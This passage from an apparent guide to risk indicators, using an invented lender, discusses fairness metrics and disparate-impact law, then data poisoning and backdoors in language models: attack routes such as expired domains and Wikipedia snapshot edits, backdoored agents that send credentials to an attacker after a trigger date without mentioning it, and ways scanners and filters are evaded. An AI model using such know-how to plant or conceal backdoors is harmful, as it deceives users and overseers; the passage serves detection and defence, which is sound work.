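With 50 applicants per group, the standard error of the log of the approval-rate ratio is 0.187. Multiplying by 1.96 and converting back from logarithms gives a 95% interval of about 0.55 to 1.15 for the ratio, so the data are consistent with both a severe disparity and no disparity. With 5,000 per group, the interval is 0.77 to 0.83. The lender knows that the groups' approval rates differ but still can't tell whether the true ratio is above or below 0.80.

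If the true approval rate were 60% for both groups, samples of 50 would produce a ratio below 0.80 about one time in six. If the true rates were 60% and 42%, a ratio of 0.70, such samples would still pass the rule about a quarter of the time. Monthly alarms on groups this small therefore mostly reflect chance. The EEOC guidelines allow evidence from a longer period when numbers are too small, and a year of applications at 50 a month would narrow the interval to about 0.72 to 0.89.

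The lender also has to decide whether to declare a breach only when the whole interval is below 0.80 or as soon as the lower end is. With 50 applicants per group and approval rates near these, it would almost never declare a breach under the first rule and almost always would under the second.

### Why the measures conflict

More data would not make the four measures agree. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a model with equal precision in two groups can't also have equal false-positive and miss rates if the groups' base rates differ. A base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome, which here is default. The result follows from an equation:

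false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

Here p is the base rate of default, so p/(1 − p) is the number of defaulters per repayer. Multiplying by (1 − miss rate) gives the number of defaulters the model refuses per repayer. The middle factor is the number of wrong refusals per correct one, so the product of all three is the share of repayers the model wrongly refuses.

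In the trial, 20% of group A and 40% of group B default. With a precision of 70% and a miss rate of 30% in both groups, the equation gives a false positive rate of 0.25 × 0.429 × 0.7 = 7.5% for group A and 0.667 × 0.429 × 0.7 = 20% for group B. This gap can appear even if nobody treated group B differently. The default rates may themselves result from past discrimination, which the equation does not account for.

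If the lender leaves group A's results as they are, it can make group B match on other measures only by changing whom it refuses:

| What the groups have in common | Group B applicants refused | Approval ratio | False-positive rate in B | Miss rate in B | Precision in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and miss rate (the trial) | 400 | 0.75 | 20% | 30% | 70% |
| Calibration | 520 | 0.60 | 26% | 9% | 70% |
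| Equalised odds | 325 | 0.84 | 7.5% | 30% | 86% |

Calibrating the model fully would widen the gap in approvals. Equalised odds would satisfy the four-fifths rule, but refused applicants would then have an 86% chance of default in group B and a 70% chance in group A. Equal approval rates would require the lender to refuse only 200 people in group B, so it would approve at least half of that group's 400 defaulters. The table covers only the arithmetic, and the lender may be unable to build a model for every row.

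Chouldechova's example was COMPAS, a Northpointe tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity, and other researchers found it well calibrated. Chouldechova analysed 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both sides' figures were correct. The base rate was 51% among black defendants and 39% among white ones. With these base rates, equal precision and equal miss rates, the equation gives a false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual gap was larger because the miss rates also differed.

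### Choosing which gap to track

An organisation therefore has to choose which gap its indicator tracks. ProPublica prioritises the people whom a model wrongly classes as risky, which for the lender means applicants who would have repaid. Northpointe holds that a rating should mean the same thing for everyone. A lender has a practical reason to agree, since it would otherwise accept different levels of risk at the same score.

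A third option is to compare selection rates. Chouldechova considers this well suited to employment or admissions, where an organisation may want or be legally obliged to select groups at equal rates, but hard to justify when predicting crime. Lending falls between these cases. A society may want to spread access to credit evenly, but an applicant who can't repay gains little from a loan.

Chouldechova views fairness as a social and ethical concept, and thinks a measure of it should therefore connect to what happens to people. Under a simple policy that gives high-risk defendants a longer sentence, the expected difference in sentence length between non-reoffenders in two groups is the extra time multiplied by the gap in false-positive rates. The lender can do the same calculation. If a wrong refusal costs an applicant $500 (an invented figure) because other lenders charge more, applicants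 who would repay lose an average of $37.50 in group A and $100 in group B.

Others reject thresholds on group gaps altogether. *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Disparate Impact Liability Guidelines Unconstitutional* (National Law Review, 2026) describes the US Justice Department's argument that liability for unequal effects alone pushes employers to make decisions by race or sex. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports a similar argument from mortgage lenders against the state's rule on such effects. The objection applies most to a lender that reacts to every alarm by adjusting approvals until the ratio passes, and less to one that looks for a cause, such as an input that predicts repayment poorly for one group.

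For the lender, the false-positive gap is probably the closest measure of the harm, but it is slow and expensive to measure. The lender could track the selection-rate ratio monthly and occasionally check the false-positive gap on a random sample. It should record this choice before seeing any results. Otherwise it could truthfully report equal precision and equal miss rates from the trial without mentioning that the model wrongly refuses 20% of repayers in one group and 7.5% in the other.

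### Missing, inferred and intersecting groups

All of these measures assume that the lender knows each applicant's group. Often it does not, because applicants can decline to answer and US credit rules limit which protected characteristics a lender may ask about. In an invented example, a lender has labels for 600 people in group A, of whom it approved 360, and 400 in group B, of whom it approved 208. The ratio of group B's approval rate to group A's is 52/60, or 0.87. Another 200 applicants gave no answer, and the lender approved half of them. If all 100 it refused belong to group B and all 100 it approved belong to group A, the ratio falls to 0.63. If the reverse is true, group A has the lower approval rate, and the ratio of its rate to group B's is 0.83. These extremes are unlikely, but the lender should report them alongside the ratio for labelled applicants.

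Some organisations infer people's groups from their names or addresses. Suppose the true approval rates are 60% for group A and 48% for group B, the groups are the same size, and the method labels 80% of each group correctly. The applicants labelled A then have an approval rate of 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 48% = 57.6%, and those labelled B have one of 50.4%. The ratio of B's rate to A's rises from 0.80 to 0.875, so random labelling errors make the gap look smaller. If the lender knows the error rate, it can recover the true gap of 12 points by dividing the apparent gap of 7.2 points by 0.6 (0.8 − 0.2). To learn the error rate, it needs a sample of applicants who have stated their group.

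The correction fails if the errors are related to approval. Suppose the method relies on addresses and puts 200 of 1,000 group B applicants in group A because they live in richer districts. If the lender approves 60% of those 200, and the remaining 800 have an approval rate of 45%, the ratio appears to be 0.75 when it is 0.80. The lender therefore can't assume inferred labels give a cautious estimate.

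Checking one characteristic at a time can miss a disparity. Suppose a lender approves 70% of men and 50% of women in group A, but 50% of men and 70% of women in group B. If all four subgroups are the same size, both groups and both sexes have an approval rate of 60%, even though the approval rate for two of the subgroups is 0.71 times the rate for the other two.

Dividing applicants into more subgroups makes large gaps in approval rates more likely to arise by chance, because each subgroup is smaller and there are more of them to compare. With six subgroups of 50 people, each with a true approval rate of 60%, the lowest observed rate will typically be about 51% and the highest about 69%. The ratio of lowest to highest is then about 0.74, below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, so a lender that treats everyone alike should expect to fail. With 5,000 people in each subgroup, the typical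 ratio is 0.97.

Bias can also appear after launch without any change to the model, which is one reason to repeat these comparisons after an input-drift alarm. In a hypothetical example, a model wrongly refuses 30% of seasonal workers who would repay but only 10% of other repayers. At launch, seasonal workers make up 5% of the repayers in group A and 10% of those in group B, so the false-positive rates are 11% and 12%. A new advertising campaign then raises the share in group B to 50%, and that group's false-positive rate rises to 20%, although the rates for seasonal workers and other repayers are unchanged. The EEOC guidelines cover a related problem with selection rates, because special recruiting can make a group's applicants unlike its usual ones.

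### Tests for language models

The lender's assistant does not approve loans, but it could treat applicants differently when it reads their documents. One way to test for this is with a question set such as BBQ, StereoSet or CrowS-Pairs, which scores a model by its choice between texts that express a stereotype and texts that don't. These tests cost little to run and are easy to repeat, but they use questions that the assistant will never receive in actual use.

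A name-swap test is closer to the assistant's real job. The tester changes only the name in a document, to suggest a different race or sex, and compares the results. The method comes from studies in which researchers sent employers similar applications under different names. Names also suggest social class, so a difference in treatment, whether by an employer or by software, may not be a response to race alone.

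A language model's answers vary from run to run, so the tester needs to know how many differences to expect when the names stay the same. Suppose the lender runs the same 1,000 payslips through the assistant twice, and the recorded income differs on 25 of them. When it changes the names, the income differs on 30. Only five extra differences could be due to the names, and chance can easily produce that many.

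Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentFairBench* that random variation can also look like bias when a test uses more than two names. Even if the names have no effect, the gap between the highest and lowest of six scores is on average about 2.25 times the gap between two. The researchers had made this mistake in an earlier draft, where they compared the spread across six names with the difference between two identical runs and took the resulting ratio of roughly 2.4 for substantial bias.

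Their final study covers 7,909 decisions by four models on invented job candidates, loan applicants and patients. Each profile came in six versions, with names that suggested a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman. The researchers asked the models to decide directly, to reason first, to simulate a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, or to say whether they needed more information. They tested for bias by comparing the spread of scores with the spread that noise would produce, and by checking whether the names had a consistent effect across profiles.

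The names had a small, consistent effect in four combinations of model and instruction, all in hiring. The effect was 0.16 to 0.31 of the standard deviation between repeated calls, and names that suggested white men got the lowest scores each time. Two other combinations had wide spreads but no consistent order. Three of the four models came from one provider, and Morla and colleagues do not present the results as a general finding about language models. The study also tested only single responses, so it doesn't cover agents that take several steps or use other software.

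Earlier audits, which Morla and colleagues summarise, differ on which groups fare worse. An and colleagues gave models about 361,000 résumés with randomised identities and found systematic disparities whose direction varied. Haim and colleagues asked models for advice about named people, using 42 prompt templates, and the advice was least favourable for names associated with black women. The lender therefore can't assume that a model's bias will match the pattern it would expect from human decisions.

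Researchers have not settled whether scores on question sets predict unequal treatment in use. Morla and colleagues argue that a model can answer questions about groups evenly and still make unequal decisions, but their results do not show this effect as they predicted. Karvonen and Marks, whose work they also summarise, provide more direct evidence of a gap between test and use. Instructions to avoid bias reduced hiring disparities in bare test prompts but stopped working once the prompts contained realistic detail. A good score in a simple test, whether a question set or a name-swap test, is therefore weak evidence about a complicated application.

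The lender should run name swaps on its own assistant, with real document formats and its own instructions, and then pass the incomes the assistant records to the scoring model. Testing the two systems separately may not be enough. In another study that Morla and colleagues cite, Madigan and colleagues simulated credit scoring by several agents and found bias that they could not attribute to any one of them.

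### Audits under New York City's Local Law 144

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, an employer can't use an automated hiring tool unless someone has audited it for bias within the past year. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the audit must include selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by race, sex and combinations of the two. An impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. The law does not cover age or disability.

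Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for these audits and by November 2024 had found 116, in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% use software to track applicants. The rest were not necessarily breaking the law, because employers have wide latitude to decide whether their software counts as an automated tool. There was no public register, and some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so outsiders could no longer track changes from year to year.

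In an earlier study that Gerchick and colleagues describe, Wright and colleagues found 386 impact ratios in 13 reports, and 96% were above the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. Information was missing for 20% of the ratios, mainly for Indigenous groups. Gerchick and colleagues then examined how applicants with no recorded race or sex could change the results in their own larger set, and found that many tools could breach the rule. They also criticise audits that use test data or combine figures in opaque ways, since a pooled ratio can conceal a disparity at one employer.

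For tools that score candidates, the law compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this measure ignores differences elsewhere in the distribution and so can't reliably detect bias. In an invented example, 50 of 100 candidates in each of two groups score above the median, giving a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them come from one group, the ratio of the groups' interview rates is 0.25. An indicator should use the cut-off that the organisation applies.

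Auditors also have to choose what to examine. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the rules do not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process. A tool can pass an audit even if the managers who read its rankings add their own bias. For the lender, an audit of the scoring model alone would miss any errors the assistant makes in reading incomes.

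### Where the law stands

In US law, disparate impact means that a practice which looks neutral harms a protected group disproportionately, even if nobody intended it. The Supreme Court recognised it in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, where white employees were almost ten times more likely to meet the employer's diploma and test requirements. Congress wrote the principle into employment law in 1991. As Paretti (2025) explains in *EEOC To Close Investigations Of Disparate Impact Discrimination*, an employer can defend such a practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business.

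Federal enforcement against disparate impact has largely stopped. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to stop using the theory, and the EEOC planned to close almost all charges based on it alone by the end of September 2025. On 16 October 2026, the EEOC sent the White House for review a final rule that would withdraw its guidance on adverse impact, probably including the four-fifths rule. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* gives a planned effective date of January 2027 and notes that Title VII would not change, so workers could still sue.

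Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had referred to an "effects test" since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC). On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the reference and stated that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability (*12 CFR Part 1002*). The new rule has applied to lenders since 21 July.

Two lawsuits challenge the CFPB's revised rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). In the first, both sides will file arguments until January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association brought the second on 29 October 2026, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). The rule was still in force in November, according to Legal 500's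 *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Amendments* (2026). If a court strikes the rule down, ECOA protects lenders that followed it in good faith, although National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* warns that it is uncertain what good faith would require.

A US lender still has legal reasons to monitor gaps between groups. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* reports that California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep strict rules against discrimination. In employment cases, an unexplained gap can also be evidence of intentional discrimination, according to National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026).

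The data for such comparisons may become scarcer. In November 2026, the EEOC sent the White House a rule to end the annual report in which larger employers count their staff by race and sex (Duane Morris, *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting*, 2026). Several states will still require their own reports.

The European Union's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Once its duties for such systems apply, their developers will have to examine training data for biases that could lead to discrimination. The Act does not set a maximum gap between groups, so a European lender would also have to choose its own measure and threshold.

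## Indicators of data poisoning

Poisoned records can be hard to find because there may be few of them, and the person who planted them usually wants them to look ordinary. Checking training data for bias, as the EU's AI Act will require, does not show whether somebody has tampered with it. An organisation therefore has to measure how easily poisoned data could get in, as well as search for any that is already there.

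### Where corrupted data gets in

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines whether an outsider could alter a model's training data, which researchers studying the effects of poisoning had long assumed was possible. Many image datasets are too large to distribute, so their publishers provide a list of web addresses and users download the images themselves. When a website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put different images at the listed addresses. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two popular datasets. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% of each of the ten datasets they examined, and at least 0.79% of the most vulnerable one.

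An attacker can also poison the copies of Wikipedia that the site periodically makes for download. The site copies its articles in a predictable order, so someone who edits an article just before its turn can get the edit into the copy. Moderators reverse most vandalism on the live site within minutes, but the edit stays in the copy. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset.

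The invented lender is exposed through several routes, some of which it cannot see:

| Route | Example at the lender | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | The vendor's language model learned from public text | Share of text from pages anyone can edit |
| Purchased or crowdsourced labels | Contractors mark the correct income on sample payslips | Records per contractor |
| Fine-tuning data | The vendor adapts the model with examples of loan documents | Examples without a verified origin |
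| User feedback | Staff corrections go back into training | Corrections per account |
| Retrieval store | The assistant looks up the lender's policy documents | People who can add or edit a document |

Feedback may look safer than web text because it comes from known users, but researchers have also planted hidden behaviour through the human ratings used to train language models. A retrieval store needs very little poison. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, cite an attack in which five false passages per question gave the attacker's answer over 90% of the time, and later ones that needed only one passage. (A planted document can also contain instructions, which makes it a prompt injection.)

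### Damage that ordinary tests miss

The crudest kind of poisoning makes a model worse at everything. An organisation can detect this by testing the model on trusted records, as it would for drift.

A backdoor is harder to find. It is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase or mark. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), Tran, Li and Mądry added 250 mislabelled images with a small mark to one category of a training set, about 5% of that category. The resulting model classified 92–93% of ordinary test images correctly, as a clean model would, but put close to 90% of marked images in the attacker's chosen category.

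Poisoning can also target one subject without using a trigger. Suppose 400 of the lender's 200,000 past loans went to one employer's staff, and someone marks 40 of their defaults as repaid. The recorded default rate for all loans falls by only 0.02 percentage points, while the rate for that employer's staff falls by 10 points.

Alber and colleagues studied this kind of targeted damage in *Nature Medicine* (2025). AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US government health agency, explains that they simulated an attack by putting false medical information into a popular training dataset. Corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm, according to NYU Langone, the lead researcher's institution. AMPLYFI's *Data poisoning the silent threat to medical market intelligence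 and LLMs* reports that standard medical benchmarks did not detect the damage.

The researchers put the false information into the data themselves, so the study does not show how easily an outsider could do so. It covers one field and one dataset, and it measured the risk of harm in a simulation rather than injuries to patients. Its warning about benchmarks is nevertheless consistent with the backdoored image model's normal test scores. *Data poisoning a threat to medical LLMs* describes a proposed remedy, which is to check a model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships. The share of answers that contradict the graph could serve as an indicator. The lender could run a similar check by comparing predicted and actual defaults for each employer, but this takes a year.

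### Why a percentage is a poor threshold

An organisation might set its tolerance for poisoned data as a share of the whole, assuming that clean data dilutes the bad. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), with proportionally more text for the larger ones. They used poisoned text to create a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

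The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest, yet the attack was about as effective on them. The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. A threshold of 0.001% would have raised an alarm for the smallest model but not for the largest, although both had the same working backdoor. At that threshold, the largest model's training text could contain more than 1,500 poisoned documents of the same length without raising an alarm, six times as many as the attack needed.

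Replacing the percentage with a universal limit of 250 documents would be a mistake, though. Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple behaviours and did not examine whether the backdoors would survive realistic safety training afterwards. In one of their smaller experiments, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) has since shown that a more complicated backdoor can survive later training on clean data, and that ordinary capability tests do not reveal it. But its main experiments poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, over 200 times as much poisoned text as Souly's 250 documents.

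Other studies disagree on how many poisoned examples an attack needs, and even on whether the count is what matters. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model 161 times to add a hidden action to an agent. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even in a case where 750 made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, an attack that shifts a model's opinions depended on the percentage of poisoned data rather than the count.

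An organisation should therefore track both the share and the absolute number of records it can't vouch for. The lender shouldn't apply any of these figures to its scoring model, because that model learns from a table of loans, not text.

### Exposure indicators

The most basic exposure indicator is the share of records with a verified origin, meaning that the organisation knows where a record came from and can confirm that nobody has changed it since. Suppose the lender can match 196,000 of its 200,000 training records to the original entries in its payment system. Its verified share is 98%, but the other 4,000 records could be more than enough for an attack. If it later trains on two million records with the same share, 40,000 will be unverified. (All the lender's figures in this section are invented.) A verified record can still be false, because an employee could have falsified the original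 entry, but verification reduces the number of people who could have falsified the record.

Carlini and colleagues recommend checksums for downloaded files. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. The publisher lists a checksum for each file, and the user recalculates it after downloading to check that the two match. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets in the study added such checks after the researchers contacted them.

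A mismatch is often harmless, since websites resize, crop and re-encode their images. Suppose a dataset contains a million images and 5% have changed for such reasons. If an attacker replaces another 100, the mismatch rate rises to 5.01%, which nobody would notice. Grouping mismatches by website and looking for sites where every file changed after the domain was sold would be more useful. A user who can do without 5% of the images could also discard every mismatch.

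Checksums can't detect poison that was already present when the publisher calculated them, such as a false edit in a Wikipedia copy. Carlini and colleagues suggest copying articles in a random order, or holding edits back long enough for moderators to reverse them. An indicator of exposure would be the share of records last edited less than a day before they were copied.

The share of data from sources anyone can edit is an upper limit on how much an attacker could poison by editing those sources, but usually a very loose one. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training dataset. That is far less than Wikipedia's full share of the dataset, but still much more than 250 documents.

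Concentration of contributors measures how much damage one dishonest person could do. If 200 contractors supply 10,000 fine-tuning examples, an average of 50 each, one who supplies 1,200 could poison as many examples as the attack in *SilentCall* typically needed. If the lender capped each contractor at 200, an attacker would need at least five accounts to supply 1,000. The cap only works if the lender checks who is behind each account, because one person can open several.

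### Looking for poisoned records

Label disagreement is how often records' labels differ from those assigned by a second person or predicted by a model trained on the rest of the data. Suppose two contractors normally disagree on 4% of payslips. If the lender has a second person check 300 of one contractor's labels, it should expect about 12 disagreements, give or take 3 or 4. A count of 30 would call for an investigation. But if the contractor had falsified only three of those labels, the expected count would rise to about 15, which is well within normal variation.

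Checking the labels in the loan records against a model's predictions would mislead the lender. Most borrowers repay, so a model would predict repayment for nearly every approved applicant. A default that someone has changed to "repaid" would match the prediction, while genuine defaults would look suspicious. The lender needs to compare the label with an independent record of payments.

A burst of near-duplicates is another warning sign, because an attacker who needs hundreds of poisoned records may write one and make small changes to it. The lender could compare new documents with each other and track how many closely match several others. Standard forms and copied policy text will also match, and an attacker can use a language model to write varied versions that are harder to match.

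Kumar and Sahaym show how much a filter's apparent success can depend on clues in the poisoned passages. A well-known attack on retrieval puts the target question at the start of every false passage, and many researchers have tested their filters on passages built this way. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question and changed nothing else, the search still retrieved 93% of the passages for their target questions, but the share missed by one published filter, RAGuard, rose from 19.1% to 76.3%.

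Poisoned examples written as ordinary, useful answers are even harder to detect. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test of several filters on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 harmless ones. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, and the best missed most of them. Draganov and colleagues used a language model as a filter and gave it a full description of their attack, but it did not reliably stop the attack.

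### Spectral signatures

Some poisoned records look ordinary to a person but stand out in the numbers a model uses internally. A trigger is a strong clue to the attacker's chosen label, so training tends to amplify it. The method that Tran and colleagues call spectral signatures exploits this by giving every training record an outlier score:

1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. Take all records with the same label, and for each one extract its representation, the list of numbers that a late layer of the model produces.
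3. Average these lists and subtract the average from each.
4. Find the direction in which the resulting points spread out most. Mathematicians call this the top singular vector, v.
5. Measure how far each record lies from the average along that direction, and square the result.
6. Remove the records with the highest scores and train a new model on the rest.

The score in step 5 is ((R − R̄) · v)², where R is the record's representation and R̄ is the average.

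Suppose ten records have the label "repaid" and each representation has only two numbers. Four clean records are at (0, 1), four more are at (0, −1), and two poisoned ones are at (5, 0). The average is (1, 0). After subtracting the average, the clean records are at (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the poisoned ones are at (4, 0). The points vary most in the first number, so each clean record scores (−1)² = 1 and each poisoned record scores 4² = 16.

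The analyst must guess the maximum number of poisoned records, and the method removes one and a half times that many. If the analyst guessed two here, it would remove three records, the two poisoned ones and one clean one. In Tran and colleagues' image experiments, the method often removed all the poisoned images, and the new model misclassified marked images about as rarely as a clean model did.

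The method removes records even if none are poisoned, so the number removed can't serve as an indicator, but the amount of spread in the main direction might. This measure rose from 1,194 to 1,613 when the researchers added mislabelled images of planes to a set of bird images. However, an organisation needs a clean set for comparison to interpret such a rise.

Rare poison is also harder to separate. Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if the squared distance between the average clean and average poisoned representation is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share and σ² is an upper bound on each group's variance in any direction. This guarantee requires a distance of about 11σ at a poisoned share of 5%, and about 155σ at 0.025%. The method may still work at shorter distances, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

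Later researchers have adapted the method to programming code. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) reports that one direction was not always enough and uses ten, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) tries to tune the method. The method was also among the 11 defences that failed to stop the attack by Draganov and colleagues. However, they took the representations from a separate, general-purpose model, so their test left out the step in which training on the poisoned data amplifies the trigger.

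### The arithmetic of rare events

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when poisoned documents are rare. If 250 of a million documents are poisoned, a filter that detects 95% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones will flag about 238 poisoned documents and about 10,000 clean ones.

| | Documents | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 250 | 95% | about 238 |
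| Clean | 999,750 | 1% | about 9,998 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | about 10,235 |

Only 2.3% of the flags are correct. A reviewer of 500 flagged documents would find about 12 poisoned ones, if they could recognise them. That is still much better than a random sample of 500, which would usually contain none. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.024%.

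The total number of flags is also a poor indicator of poisoning. Without poison, the filter would flag about 10,000 documents, so the attack adds only about 2.4%. If a slight change in the clean documents raised the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.03%, it would add more flags than the attack.

Real filters can be much worse than this. *TraceGuard* (2026) presents a filter for datasets of captioned images that found an average of 98.4% of poisoned examples, with a false-positive rate of 5.4%. At those rates, it would produce about 54,000 flags in the example above, and fewer than 0.5% of them would be correct. An earlier filter in the same comparison found 46.9% of poisoned examples, with a false-positive rate of 23.0%.

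The advertised rate may also not hold in practice. Kumar and Sahaym found that 12 of 21 published evaluations of defences for retrieval stores did not report a false-positive rate at the threshold the filter would use. In their own tests, a filter with a target of 1% wrongly flagged 10.3% of clean documents, a simple near-duplicate check flagged 3.9%, and a filter that looks for contradictions between documents flagged 42.0%. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), the share of poisoned documents detected by a filter based on GPT-4 ranged from 14.2% to 89.3%, depending on the attack.

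A second check can help if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If the 10,235 flagged documents went through another filter with the same error rates, about 226 poisoned and 100 clean documents would remain flagged, so 69% of the flagged documents would be poisoned. If both filters reacted to unusual wording, they would make many of the same mistakes, and adding the second would help much less.

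False alarms matter less if the organisation deletes flagged documents instead of investigating them. In the example, it would lose 1% of its clean data and leave 12 or 13 poisoned documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed to compromise models in Souly and colleagues' experiments. A company that trains on web text may find this loss acceptable. The lender might not, since the deleted records could come mostly from a small group of borrowers, and removing them would worsen the model's bias.

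### Scanning a finished model

Buyers rarely see a model's training data, so they have to look for signs of poisoning in the model itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that uses three signs. The first is that a backdoored model tends to repeat fragments of its poisoned training data when given special formatting tokens. The other two appear when the input contains the trigger, the phrase that activates the backdoor. The model's attention, which determines which parts of the input affect the next word, focuses on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the text, and the output becomes much less varied. The scanner extracts memorised text, picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them as possible triggers. Incomplete versions of a trigger often work too, which makes the search easier.

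*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a scanner detected 36 of 41 models poisoned with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean models. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate, because a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would still clear all 13 about a quarter of the time.

Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner needs the model's weights and works less well when the trigger leads to varied outputs. A trigger may also be a topic rather than a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of the scanner's first step on a model whose backdoor involved an obsession with Harry Potter. Only 1 of 512 text samples from the model was related to the backdoor.

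*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that searches a model's weights for backdoor triggers without running the model. The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. When the attacker adapted the training to avoid the scan, the method succeeded in 0 of 16 cases, and the backdoor was no less effective.

A buyer should test a scanner on a model with a known backdoor before relying on it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) uses Gaperon, a public set of English and French models whose developers planted harmless triggers that make a model switch languages. The released models did not reliably respond to the triggers in early tests, so a buyer using them would first have to confirm that the backdoor works.

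### What a buyer can measure

Pallakonda and colleagues compared four checks that require different levels of access. Their poisoned agents almost always behaved normally until the system date reached a chosen year, then sent the user's credentials to an attacker while doing the requested work.

| What the buyer needs | Check | Did it detect the backdoor? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's actions | Inspect each action before it runs | Yes, with a 1.73% false-positive rate |
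| The model's weights | Run the model with high randomness and look for unexpected actions | Yes |
| The original model and the training recipe | Train a clean version and compare the weights | Yes |
| A set of benchmarks and the training recipe | Compare scores with those of a clean version | No |

The first check caught every malicious action, but all of them were the same command in different conversations, so the result doesn't show whether the check would catch other commands. At the standard setting, none of the agents' replies mentioned the hidden action, so their own reports didn't help detect it.

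The lender rents its assistant's language model and has no access to the weights, so it can use only the first check. At 20,000 actions a month, a false-positive rate of 1.73% would produce about 350 false alarms a month. The lender could do better with strict rules, because the assistant has few legitimate actions. For example, an email to any address other than the applicant's should trigger an alarm. The lender can also ask the vendor for exposure indicators, such as the number of fine-tuning examples without a verified origin, but it would have to trust the answer or pay for an audit.

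A clean result from any of these checks is strong evidence only if the check is likely to find the kind of backdoor an attacker would use. Suppose 1 in 100 models has a backdoor, and a scanner finds 88% of backdoors and never flags a clean model. After a clean scan, the chance of a backdoor falls from 1% to about 0.12%. If the attacker uses a method that the scanner detects only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to about 0.9%.

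More testing doesn't necessarily help either. Five of the six poisoned agents in *SilentCall* also took the hidden action on 0.2% to 0.6% of requests dated before the chosen year, so a long trial that inspected every action would probably have exposed them. The sixth never took it in 1,000 such requests, but took it on 99.7% of requests dated in the chosen year. Its clean results on earlier dates were almost no evidence of how it would behave on later ones.

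For the data it controls, the lender can make a count of zero more meaningful by measuring how much its checks miss. It could add 50 false repayment records to a copy of its training data and count how many its staff find without being told which they are. If they find 45, a count of zero in the real data is fairly good evidence that it contains few records like those 50. It is only weak evidence about types of false record that nobody thought to include in the test.

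## Indicators of prompt injection

A payslip containing injected instructions can change what the invented lender's assistant does within seconds of arriving, whereas a poisoned training record can take months to do any harm. But the lender has more chances to notice prompt injection than poisoning, because the injected text has to pass through the lender's systems to work.

### Direct and indirect injection

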